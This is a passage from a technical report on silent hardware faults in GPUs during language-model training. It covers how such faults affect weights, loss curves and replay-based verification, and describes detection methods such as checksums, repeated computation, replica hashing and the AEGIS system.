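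Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors in the simulation changed only one bit. The flips were most common in the least significant bits, where they change a number only slightly. Errors on CPUs also tend to be small, but they more often change only one bit. Wang and colleagues found that 72% to 98% of the patterned errors on Alibaba's CPUs changed a single bit, depending on the data type. Four-fifths of the errors in 32-bit floating-point numbers changed the value by less than 5%, and 99.9% of those in 64-bit numbers changed it by less than 0.02%.

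A lasting defect can flip a single bit, just as cosmic radiation can in a healthy chip. One of Lei and colleagues' eight faulty machines had a one-bit memory error that ECC missed. It occurred between the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction, and the backward pass, when it computes the gradient. Nobody could have told from the number of flipped bits whether that fault was transient.

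### Timing

Zheng and colleagues measured occurrence rates from 100% down to 0.000001%, so a defective chip can pass a long series of replays. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a tester needs about 3/p replays, where p is the occurrence rate. That is about 150 replays for a chip that fails in 2% of them and 300 million for the rarest faults, which would take more than nine years at one replay per second.

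The rate of two in a billion that Lei and colleagues estimated for their faulty matrix multiplication probably refers to individual numbers in the output, of which each replay produces many. It is not an occurrence rate in this sense, because if only two replays in a billion had gone wrong, 920,000 replays would have produced 0.002 errors on average, and the researchers saw at least three. The per-number reading also helps to explain how the same GPU could spoil one of 50 small training runs, since a training run computes a huge number of these values.

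Part of the irregularity comes from the inputs. Lei and colleagues multiplied the two input matrices by various factors and found that errors occurred only in certain ranges. As training changes the weights, the values in a kernel can move into or out of these ranges, so a chip may work correctly for weeks and then begin to fail without any change in the hardware.

A defective chip may not make the same errors each time it is given the same inputs. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss, which measures the model's error, jumped in at least six runs, at different steps. Runs 3 and 4 went normally. The engineers eventually confirmed that the cluster contained a defective GPU.

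Vavelidou and colleagues saw the same irregularity at the level of single CPU instructions. In 24% of the errors on the servers they studied most closely, the instruction's two executions gave different wrong results. They also ran instructions that had failed in a loop for 100 hours on each core, using the inputs that had caused the original errors. This reproduced the fault on only one of 14 servers. Sequences with a median of 15 instructions reproduced it on two. They conclude that the instructions executed just before the faulty one largely determine whether it fails.

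A verifier should not expect the trainer's GPU to reproduce the wrong value that the trainer committed to. Another error in the same kernel, even with a different wrong value, supports a hardware fault as the explanation, while a series of correct results is only weak evidence against it.

A restart can make a fault harder to find. In one case described by Lei and colleagues, a diagnostic tool reported a memory fault before a restart and found nothing immediately afterwards, but the fault returned a month later. A trainer who wants to document a hardware fault should therefore test the suspect GPU before restarting it.

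### No trace in the hardware's own records

Zheng and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would make this testing unnecessary. They compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in hardware error reports, performance counters or status registers. The number of memory errors logged by ECC was unrelated to the wrong results, and clock frequencies and temperatures were normal. They conclude that the only way to detect such faults is to check the computed results. GPU R was a partial exception, because its FP64 calculations took 50 times longer than they should. Language-model training makes little use of FP64, so even this sign could go unnoticed.

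A defective GPU may fail more often when it is hot, even if it runs no hotter than a healthy one. Wang and colleagues found that the error rate rose exponentially with temperature on six of the 27 faulty CPUs they studied closely. One CPU failed a particular test only above 59°C, well within its permitted range, and ran the same test without errors for several days at lower temperatures. A verifier who tests a single suspect GPU in a cool, otherwise idle machine may therefore fail to reproduce an error that occurred in a fully loaded cluster.

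The hardware leaves no record of the fault, so an honest trainer usually cannot prove it with a log entry, and the lack of one is no reason for suspicion.

### Why stress tests miss most defective chips

The obvious way to check a suspect GPU is to run a diagnostic program on it. Published figures for how well this works range from 20% to about 70%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) detected about 70% of defective GPUs in production. Lei and colleagues repeat that figure and add their own result for eight machines. Zheng and colleagues compared three other test methods.

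| Test | Defective GPUs or machines tested | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| EUD | ByteDance production GPUs | about 70% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | confirmed cases from training clusters | 37.5% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | the same confirmed cases | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a standard stress test | the same confirmed cases | 20% |
| Vendor's diagnostics | eight machines that had passed stress tests and then erred in training | 25% (2 of 8) |

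The percentages for the confirmed cases fit a total of 40, the number of defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues had found by replaying production workloads. They would then correspond to 15, 12 and 8 GPUs.

Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of GPUs. If a test detects 70 out of 100 defective GPUs before deployment and the operator removes them, the same test will later detect few of the 30 that entered the cluster. Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure to this screening.

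A verifier will usually deal with GPUs that have already passed such tests, so the figures between 20% and 40% are the better guide. Even these may be too high, because they count only GPUs that someone eventually identified as defective. Vavelidou and colleagues point out a similar bias in Google's pool of suspect servers, which over-represents the kinds of defect that existing tests can detect.

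The tests do poorly because of the kinds of errors defective chips make. GPU-Burn runs matrix multiplications in a loop, but only four of ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication. A test that runs the right kernel may still miss the fault if it uses the wrong inputs or stops too soon. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the machines behind one fault that depended on the number format.

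CPU testers have the same difficulty with much larger collections of tests. In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the manufacturer's 633 test programs never found an error. Wang and colleagues also identified a defective instruction that seven of the programs used, but only two of the seven detected the defect. They attributed this to how often each program used the instruction. Vavelidou and colleagues checked that explanation on 22 faulty servers, each of which only one program had detected. On 13 of them, another program had used the failing instruction more often without detecting anything.

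More testing time helps, but it doesn't always reproduce a chip's errors. Vavelidou and colleagues tested 20 servers for more than 2,000 hours each. All 20 had failed at least one earlier test, but six showed no errors in any of the experiments.

Tests can also find a fault too late. Meta runs directed tests when it takes machines out of service for maintenance, and needs 45 to 60 days to cover its whole fleet. A chip that starts to fail just after its test could corrupt training for up to two months before it is tested again.

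A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, but it isn't conclusive. Wan and colleagues report that EUD sometimes flags healthy machines as faulty. A verifier should therefore check whether the suspect GPU also gives wrong results in the kernel where the mismatch began.

### Why close measurement can lower the error rate

To find the exact operation that fails, engineers add instrumentation, extra code that records or checks intermediate results. When Zheng and colleagues instrumented defective GPUs whose error rates they had already measured, the rate fell on two of them. The instrumented runs also produced NaN values that had not appeared before. They attribute this to changes in operation timing and thread scheduling. If an error occurs only when certain operations coincide, the extra code can prevent it by making them run at different times.

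Similar effects on CPUs have more than one cause. After Alibaba updated the software that ran its test programs, without changing the programs themselves, one faulty processor failed less often. Wang and colleagues found that the new software was more efficient, so the processor stayed cooler. In experiments by Vavelidou and colleagues, several kinds of check combined sometimes missed servers that one kind had caught by itself, probably because the added instructions changed the sequence that triggered the error.

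Extra code can also expose a fault. One of Google's servers showed errors only when the researchers added instructions that emptied the processor's cache, forcing it to fetch data from main memory again. Instrumentation can therefore raise or lower the measured error rate, and a tester cannot predict which.

A verifier who wants to know how often a GPU fails should first replay the original kernels unchanged and compare only their final outputs. Instrumentation can then help locate the error. If the error disappears when instrumentation is added, the GPU may still be defective.

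## What a fault does to the weights that the verifier compares

A wrong value in a kernel causes a mismatch only if it changes the weights that the trainer commits. Experiments with real and simulated faults show three possible outcomes:

- The error disappears before it reaches the weights, and the replay matches.
- The error changes the weights but the loss curve stays normal. The replay then fails although nothing in the run looked wrong.
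- The error causes a spike in the loss or an invalid value, which anyone reading the training logs can see.

The second outcome turns up in all the main experiments, so a verifier can conclude little from a normal loss curve.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a fault

To measure the effect of a fault, researchers need to know what weights the run would have reached without it. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They trained the same model on a faulty server and a healthy one at the same time, using a compiler that keeps the order of operations the same. All the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference between a faulty server and a healthy one had to come from SDC.

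They compared the faulty server with a healthy one at three levels. First, they compared the output of every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a language model's layer) and overwrote the faulty server's results with the correct ones before the next block began. Next, they let errors build up within a single training step, compared the gradients, then copied the healthy weights to the faulty server. Finally, they let errors build up over the whole training period.

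The other two experiments used simulated faults. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced these in software while training small language models on 16 GPUs, one of which they treated as faulty. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions and restored them immediately afterwards, so that only the computation was wrong.

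| | Ma and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues | Altenbernd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | real defects | simulated defects, one per run | bit flips in matrix multiplication |
| Models (number of weights) | about 4 to 8 billion | 124 and 355 million | 60 million to 1.3 billion |
| Hardware in each run | one faulty server | 16 GPUs, one treated as faulty | one GPU |
| Scale | 15 faulty servers | 7,664 complete training runs | runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps |

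Each design has its own bias. Ma and colleagues ran the entire training on faulty hardware, so their results probably overstate what one defective chip does in a cluster of thousands. Overwriting the results also slowed the chips, which seems to have made some faults rarer. One server rarely made errors in the block-level experiment but produced wrong gradients at every step in the next. Tyagi and colleagues used only error patterns that had escaped the GPU's own protection, so their results don't show how many faults disappear earlier. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults far more often than they occur in production and describe their experiments as stress tests.

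### Errors that never reach the weights

Rounding can remove a small error. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so if a fault changes an intermediate result from 1 to 1.001, rounding it to BF16 changes it back to 1. A defective chip may also make no errors during a given segment.

The best evidence that this happens on real hardware comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on six question-answering tasks on each of the 15 faulty servers. In 28 of the 90 runs, the resulting model gave exactly the same answers as the one from the healthy server. In each of the other 62, at least 2.5% of the answers differed. The absence of smaller differences suggests that the weights in the 28 runs were identical too, although matching answers do not prove it. Two servers matched the healthy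 one on all six tasks, yet both had produced wrong gradients in an earlier experiment.

A matching replay therefore does not prove that the trainer's hardware was healthy. But the verifier does not need to investigate, because the segment ended with the weights that the declared procedure should produce.

### Changed weights behind a normal loss curve

In their longest comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights from scratch for 2,500 steps. The loss curves from the faulty servers were nearly identical to the healthy server's, but the faulty servers' weights moved steadily away from the correct values. On one faulty server, the weights were still correct at step 450 and then diverged quickly.

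Individual errors behind this drift could be very large. On one server, 2.9% of the values in the attention outputs were wrong on average, and on several servers some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The effect on the gradient was much smaller. At the worst step on each server, the length of the gradient error ranged from practically zero to 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, with a median of 0.8% across servers. A gradient computed from one batch is only a rough estimate of the best direction, so an error of this size need not slow learning noticeably.

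Tyagi and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated faults. They judged each model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and counted a run as unchanged if its perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free baseline. Fault-free runs also varied by up to 1%. Between 57% and 76% of the faulty runs were unchanged by this standard, depending on the model and number format. When faults occurred in 1% of steps, perplexity was indistinguishable from the baseline, but the weights moved steadily away from it. When they occurred in 0.5% of steps or fewer, the distance stayed close to zero, though a verifier who compares hashes would still see a mismatch.

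Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into 15 matrix-multiplication kernels, one at a time. The weights changed in every case, but the loss usually stayed near normal. A larger change in the weights did not always mean a higher loss, probably because some weights matter more than others. *TrainSDC* (2026) also describes wrong values reaching the weights while the loss looks normal.

It is less clear whether this hidden drift makes the model worse. In the fine-tuning runs by Ma and colleagues, most models from faulty servers were about as accurate as those from the healthy server. Their answers usually differed from the healthy model's by no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. The exception was a science task, where up to 21% of answers differed, compared with 15% for reshuffling. Tyagi and colleagues, however, found lower scores on two language tests even for models with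 near-normal perplexity. The replay will fail in either case, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the model was damaged.

### Spikes and invalid values

The errors that everyone can see tend to be extremely large. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit of a BF16 number in turn, in about one in ten training steps. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two that depends on the bit's position.

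| Bit flipped | Factor by which the number changes | Effect on the loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or fraction | at most 2, or a reversed sign | none visible |
| Three lowest exponent bits | 2 to 16 | none visible |
| Next two exponent bits | 256 or 65,536 | higher loss |
| Three highest exponent bits | more than 4 billion | NaN |

The effect of a fault also depends on how often it occurs. The researchers flipped a high exponent bit in one sensitive kernel and measured the loss after 1,000 steps. The loss was 4.30 in healthy training, 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step. With one fault per thousand steps, it was also 4.30, so a single severe error can cause a spike and leave no visible effect by the end of the run.

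Whether the model recovers can depend on when the loss jumps. On some servers that Ma and colleagues tested, the loss jumped in the middle of fine-tuning and then settled. On one server it jumped near the end, and the finished model answered every question in that task wrongly. Two of the 90 runs produced models with zero accuracy, both on that server.

The number format also affects how visible a fault is. Tyagi and colleagues report that 17% of the faulty runs of their smaller model crashed in FP16, 27% in BF16 and 42% in the 8-bit format FP8. Very few of the models that survived in FP8 were noticeably worse, while 11% of all FP16 runs finished with a changed perplexity. These shares depend on how often the researchers injected faults, so they don't predict how often a defective chip will crash a production run.

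The two injection experiments gave conflicting results on where in a training step a fault does the most visible damage. Altenbernd and colleagues saw almost no effect on the loss from faults in the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward-pass faults were among the most likely to crash a run, while errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm. Part of the explanation may be that Tyagi and colleagues averaged gradients over 16 GPUs, which dilutes an error in one GPU's weight gradients, while Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU. The groups also injected different types of fault, as one corrupted patches of a kernel's output and the other corrupted single bits of its input. A verifier should not assume that a fault in a particular part of the step would have shown up in the loss.

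Training software often skips the weight update when the loss is NaN, which keeps the invalid value out of the weights. But if a hardware fault caused the NaN, a replay on healthy hardware won't produce it and will carry out the update, so its weights will still differ from the original run's.

Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a limit, has a similar problem. If the computed length is infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero and the whole gradient is lost. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a single faulty GPU could thus discard every replica's work for that step, though they did not test this on a cluster.

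Repeating the damaged step is a better remedy. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults about once every 100 steps, and after 10,000 steps the loss of their smallest model was 3.61 instead of 3.50. When they recomputed each suspicious step, the loss returned to 3.50, and the two larger models also recovered. However, they switched the fault off during the recomputation, and their detector targeted only harmful updates. Smaller errors would remain in the weights, so a run with a fully repaired loss curve could still fail a bit-for-bit replay.

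### Why the final distance does not reveal the size of the error

Over a long run, a serious fault often pushes the weights no further from their correct values than a slight one does. The servers that Ma and colleagues tested differed enormously in how often they made errors and how large those errors were, but on most of them the weights drifted at similar rates. The researchers suggest that the fault only starts the divergence, and that the training process then drives the faulty run and the correct one apart.

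Experiments without any hardware fault support this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical image-recognition networks deterministically and slightly changed the weights of one. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. Later in training, the distance between the networks hardly depended on the size of the original change. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

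Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The finished networks varied about as much as networks trained with different starting weights or a different order of data. Sensitivity also lasted longer than in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. When Summers and Dinneen introduced random variation only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, the results varied almost as much as before. This difference may be because their variation continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change.

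These networks were small, and large language models may diverge at different rates. Still, a verifier who replays a long stretch and finds a large difference cannot tell whether the difference began with a badly wrong number or a tiny rounding difference. Replaying short segments limits this problem.

### Faults, rounding noise and deliberate changes

No one has measured faults, ordinary numerical noise and deliberate changes in the same training run. The published figures allow a rough comparison if each difference is expressed as a share of the quantity it affects.

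| Cause of the difference | Size | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in one GPU operation (Summers and Dinneen) | 0.003% | the operation's output |
| Numerical noise in a 50-step replay of an image network (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.5% to 8.4% | the segment's movement |
| Real defects, worst step on each server (Ma and colleagues) | 0% to 5.1% | the correct gradient |
| One swapped example in a batch of 256 (calculation) | about 4% | the correct gradient |
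| Reversed sign on a tenth of the gradient (calculation) | about 63% | the correct gradient |
| Skipped segment (Nguyen and colleagues) | 100% | the segment's movement |

The noise range is a tenth of the image network's tolerances, because SciCheck sets them at ten times the largest honest error.

The figure for the swapped example assumes that the gradients of the old and new examples differ by ten times the length of the batch's average gradient. Averaging over 256 examples reduces the difference to 10/256 of that length, or about 4%. Reversing an entry's sign changes it by twice its size. If all entries are equally large and a tenth of them change sign, the error is 2 × √0.1, or about 63%, of the gradient's length.

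This comparison clearly reveals large-scale cheating, but a small deliberate change can be the same size as a hardware error. Both can also be smaller than the numerical noise in a nondeterministic replay. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a false declaration about only a few data points. If training is deterministic and the verifier replays the segment where a training example was swapped, the swap causes a mismatch, but a hardware fault also causes one, and comparing hashes cannot distinguish between them.

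Harmless differences are easier to tell apart from deliberate ones in some related problems. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) compares files of quantized models, whose weights are rounded to a few widely spaced values to save memory. A rule fitted to harmless differences between software environments flagged every model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been tampered with, and raised no false alarms. This works because each altered weight must change by at least the step between two neighboring values. Training updates can be far smaller than that, so a verifier can't rely on such a minimum difference in a replay.

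### Why a tolerance absorbs some faults and not others

SciCheck's tolerance and the rounding threshold in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) both reflect only the noise of healthy hardware. The rounding threshold comes from running the same layer on different types of GPU. Whether a fault passes the check depends on how many weights it affects, how the optimizer handles it and how long the segment is.

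The optimizer can shrink a very large error. All three fault experiments used a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the update. Suppose a weight has had a constant gradient for a long time, and a fault then makes one gradient 1,000 times too large. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, the new averages are:

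- gradient: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9
- squared gradient: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,001.

The update is 100.9/√1,001, or about 3.2 times its normal size. In a model with eight billion weights and equally large gradients, the fault changes the whole gradient by 1.1% but the whole update by only 0.002%. In a one-step segment, this change in the update would pass even SciCheck's minimum tolerance of 0.0001 (0.01%).

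A fault that affects every weight is more likely to exceed the verifier's tolerance. If clipping reduces the entire gradient to zero for one step, Adam continues with its running average, and each weight in this example moves only 90% as far as it should. In a one-step segment, that 10% error exceeds the image network's strictest tolerance of 5%. If the same fault occurs at the start of a 50-step segment, the lost movement adds up to about one normal step, or 2% of the total, and the segment passes the check. These figures assume constant gradients and ignore any further divergence between the two runs.

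A large but brief error may therefore pass the check, while a small error that recurs in every step fails it. The thousandfold error also remains in the average of squared gradients for thousands of steps. Fifty steps after the error, the affected weight is moving at only about 5% of its normal speed. SciCheck compares only the weights at the end of a segment, so it can miss damage that is mostly in the optimizer's running averages. It would catch this damage if it compared those averages as well.

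Choi and colleagues divide the difference by the average distance that the original run and the replay moved, whereas SciCheck divides it by the replay's distance alone. If the original run skipped a segment, so that its start and end weights are identical, the first measure gives 2 and the second gives 1. A verifier therefore cannot take a tolerance from one scheme and use it in the other.

### What a verifier can learn from the loss curve

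A trainer may blame a mismatch on a faulty chip even though the loss curve looks normal. The verifier should not reject this explanation just because the loss didn't spike, since real faults have changed the weights without causing one. But a normal curve doesn't support the explanation either, because someone who secretly swaps a few examples, or trains competently on forbidden data, can also produce a smooth curve.

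A spike in the loss or the gradient is only slightly more informative. Altenbernd and colleagues note that spikes also occur in healthy training because of the data or the settings. If the verifier replays the segment on healthy hardware and the same spike appears, a random hardware fault is an unlikely cause. If the spike disappears, the verifier knows roughly where the two runs diverged but still has to find the cause.

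## How trainers catch faults during the run, and what records this leaves

Most hardware faults leave the loss curve looking normal, so trainers who want to catch them have to check the computations directly. The number of honest mismatches a verifier will find depends largely on how well these checks work. The checks also leave records from the time of the fault, which can help explain the remaining mismatches.

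### Checksums on matrix products

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in language-model training. A checksum can test a product AB without computing it a second time. Let **1** stand for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and because matrix multiplication is associative,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side sums each row of the finished product AB. The right side sums each row of B, then multiplies A by the resulting column. A wrong entry in AB changes only the left side, so the two sides no longer agree. For two n-by-n matrices, the product takes about 2n³ operations and the check about 4n². At n = 4,096, the check adds only 0.05% to the arithmetic, although reading the matrices again takes extra time. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) traces the method to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham.

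For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the product should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The column sums of A give the expected column sums of the product in the same way. Suppose a defective chip returns 46 instead of 50 for the last entry.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected row sum |
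|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 46 | 89 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 68 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The second row and the second column are both 4 too low, which identifies the wrong entry and the size of the error.

Errors can also cancel. If the chip added 4 to the two entries on one diagonal and subtracted 4 from the other two, every row and column sum would stay the same. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, avoid this by replacing the ones with random weights, which they draw only after the GPU has finished the product so that a fault cannot depend on them. Their test misses an error with probability at most 2⁻¹⁴¹, but this bound holds only for exact integer arithmetic, and training uses rounded numbers. Accidental errors will rarely cancel,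 but a dishonest trainer could arrange for them to, so a verifier checking a product supplied by the trainer has more reason to use random weights.

A checksum tests only the multiplication. If a memory fault has already corrupted A, both sides use the corrupted A and agree.

### Why low precision hides errors

On real hardware the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, because each rounds at different points. The trainer therefore needs a tolerance, which has to be large in BF16. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. Suppose one row of a product should be 257 and 301, which sum to 558, and a fault turns 257 into 258.

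| | Entries | Row sum | Gap from 558 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chip, entries rounded to BF16 | 256, 300 | 556 | 2 |
| Faulty chip, entries rounded to BF16 | 258, 300 | 558 | 0 |
| Healthy chip, entries in FP32 | 257, 301 | 558 | 0 |
| Faulty chip, entries in FP32 | 258, 301 | 559 | 1 |

Only the faulty row passes the check perfectly in BF16. The fault is easy to see in FP32, which stores 16 more fraction bits.

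Trainers can run the check in FP32 while training in BF16. A GPU's tensor cores multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in FP32, and they round to BF16 only when they store the result. Lei and colleagues therefore compute the row sums from the FP32 values inside the kernel, before rounding. They tested this with injected errors as large as the typical rounding gap in FP32. The FP32 checksums detected nearly all of these errors, while the BF16 checksums detected almost none and needed errors about 10,000 times larger before they detected as many.

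Small errors matter because a fault in the middle of a long sum often changes the total only slightly. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, flipped bits in running sums on an H100 GPU, and the resulting errors were often only 2% to 9% of a typical entry. They check the matrix product after the kernel outputs it in FP32, so the trainer doesn't need to modify the kernel. This adds memory traffic, which they estimate takes 3% to 11% of the multiplication time for typical large matrices, on top of the time for the check itself.

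FlashAttention needs a different check because it never stores its large intermediate matrices. Lei and colleagues use a property of attention itself. Attention mixes pieces of information using a matrix P of shares, and each row of P adds up to 1. In the backward pass, the kernel computes one of its output gradients as dV = PᵀdO, where dO is the incoming gradient. Adding up the columns gives

**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO,

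so dV and dO must have the same column sums. An error in an earlier step that stops the rows of P from adding up to 1 breaks this equality too, so one cheap comparison covers several computations.

### Results that training computes twice

Training already repeats some of its work. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all takes too much memory, so many trainers discard them and recompute them during the backward pass. If the kernels are deterministic, both computations must give identical bits, so a check for faults can compare the results without a tolerance.

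AEGIS stores a fingerprint of the first result instead of the result itself. It computes the fingerprint by combining the bits of all the numbers with exclusive-or (XOR). Any single changed bit changes the fingerprint, but two changes in the same bit position cancel. *TrainSDC* adds a second fingerprint that also depends on each number's place in the result, which makes cancellation less likely. An error early in a chain of operations usually carries through to the end, so AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in each chain.

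Comparing repeated results works for many kinds of kernel and also catches some memory faults, including the one-bit error that ECC missed at ByteDance. It caught 12 of the 18 incidents in the AEGIS deployment, while checksums and the warnings based on them caught the other six. ByteDance applied checksums to only a small sample of computations to save time, so these counts don't show that checksums are the weaker method.

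A trainer can also repeat a computation just to check the result. Lei and colleagues report that the developers of LongCat, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, do this with the backward pass of attention. Repeating it less often saves time but leaves more computations unchecked.

All these comparisons miss an error if the same circuit makes it both times, because the results agree. Napolean and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method, which recomputes suspicious entries on the same GPU. Many real defects cause errors only occasionally, so recomputing still catches them, but a fault with an occurrence rate near 100% could go undetected.

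### Hashing the weights on each replica

Data-parallel replicas start each step with the same weights and apply the same averaged gradient, so their weights should stay identical bit for bit. Poolside, which trained the larger of its two Laguna models on 6,144 GPUs, regularly hashes the weights on each replica and compares the hashes, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* lists a setting for how often to run a similar check in the company's training software.

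The check detects errors that occur after the replicas have averaged their gradients. In the toy model from the beginning, suppose both replicas receive the correct average of 4, but replica A then computes 2 − 0.4 as 1.5. Replica B gets 1.6, so the hashes differ. With three or more replicas, the one whose hash differs from the others is probably faulty.

An error before the averaging leaves no such difference between the replicas. In the original toy example, both replicas ended at the same wrong weight, so their hashes would match. Comparing hashes therefore can't check most of the arithmetic in a training step, which takes place before the averaging. It also misses errors in the weight update if the trainer divides that work among the replicas to save memory, because only one GPU then computes each weight's update and every replica copies the result.

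Poolside found one machine that silently produced wrong results and drove the gradient norm up to about a million. The company cites this case as an example of what its hash checks are for. However, an abnormal gradient points to an error before the averaging, which hashes alone could not reveal, so the machine may have made errors both before and after the averaging. It had also been used in earlier runs, where it caused only subtle symptoms because the activations were smaller.

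The hashes also exposed software bugs. In one case, saving and restoring a checkpoint left one replica with optimizer settings in FP64 while all the others used FP32. Because replay always begins by restoring a checkpoint, a bug like this can make an honest segment fail on healthy hardware.

### Replaying suspicious steps

While training Gemini 2.5, Google monitored the run's metrics and immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. Deterministic training should give the same result each time, so if the repeated step gives a different one, at least one of the two is wrong. Google then compared checksums of intermediate results from each chip to find the source, according to *Gemini 2.5*. If the results match, the suspicious metrics probably come from the data or the model itself.

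At the rates given earlier, 100,000 steps would include 250 repeats, and 15 of these would reveal real hardware corruption. The other 235 would be false alarms, each requiring only one extra step. The system found chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes and excluded them. In earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might be corrupt.

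The method catches only errors that disturb the metrics, and a simple metric such as the loss can be of little help. *TrainSDC* found that when ten numbers at a time were corrupted in a small Llama model, replaying steps after a loss spike did not reduce the damage to the final loss.

*TrainSDC* computes the queries and keys (two of the three inputs to attention) twice and compares the fingerprints of the results. In selected layers it also checks whether one GPU's activations grow much more than those of the others. If a check raises an alarm, it discards the gradients before they change the weights and repeats the step. This slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on a small Qwen model.

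| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in fault-free steps | 1 in 814 | 0 in 814 |
| Forward-pass faults detected, all sizes | 71% | 63% |
| Faults with 10 wrong numbers detected | 43% | 41% |
| Faults with 100,000 wrong numbers detected | 86% | 78% |

The system found every error in the queries and keys, so all the misses came from computations that it does not repeat. It has no detector for the backward pass, but it scales the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. This protects the model's quality, but the wrong value still enters the weights. The experiments also used only one-time faults and disabled them during the replay, so the detection rates may not hold for a defective chip that produces another error.

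NVIDIA's software can also repeat a training step. According to the documentation page *core.rerun state machine*, the tool restores the state of the random-number generators before the repeat and can keep a file of rejected results. The tool is off by default, so a trainer who never turned it on will have no such file.

### AEGIS as a complete system

AEGIS combines checksums with the comparison of repeated results. It separates a quick test, which may raise false alarms, from a slower one that confirms the error:

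1. Right after a protected computation, AEGIS calculates its checksums or its fingerprint.
2. If the gap between two checksums exceeds a threshold, AEGIS saves what it needs to repeat the suspicious part. For most products this is one row of the input and the matching row of the output. For repeated computations it saves the two fingerprints.
3. The task waits until the GPU is idle, which happens regularly because GPUs wait for data from one another. AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each step for tasks that are left over.
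4. AEGIS recomputes the saved part and compares it bit for bit with the original, or compares the two fingerprints.
5. If they differ, AEGIS reports the GPU and the computation. The trainer can then remove the GPU and return to the previous checkpoint.

The threshold follows the rounding gaps seen during the run. It doubles after an alarm and falls again after a period without alarms. A threshold that is slightly too low does little harm, because a false alarm triggers only a small recomputation in idle time.

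Checking every protected computation slowed training by 1.6% on average, or 2.4% if the checksums also covered the products that give the weight gradients. The sampled checks used in production slowed it by 0.86%. In the earlier example of 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days, the fullest checks would take about 5.1 million GPU-hours and the sampled checks about 1.9 million. The verifier's 100 replays of hourly segments would take 10 million.

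Lei and colleagues also ran AEGIS on their eight known faulty machines, with ten training runs on each. It detected all eight, while the vendor's diagnostics detected two. No single AEGIS method detected all eight. The result is little evidence of how well AEGIS detects defects that nobody has noticed yet.

The researchers looked for faults that AEGIS had missed in production by repeating whole training tasks and examining unexplained crashes. They found only the GPU mentioned earlier, but they accept that these searches may also have missed rare faults.

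A separate part of AEGIS issues warnings without confirming them. It compares checksum gaps across replicas and flags a GPU whose gap is far larger than the others', for example a million times larger. ByteDance received 21 such warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from the one suspicious GPU in which offline tools found no fault. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. Lei and colleagues do not explain the remaining warning.

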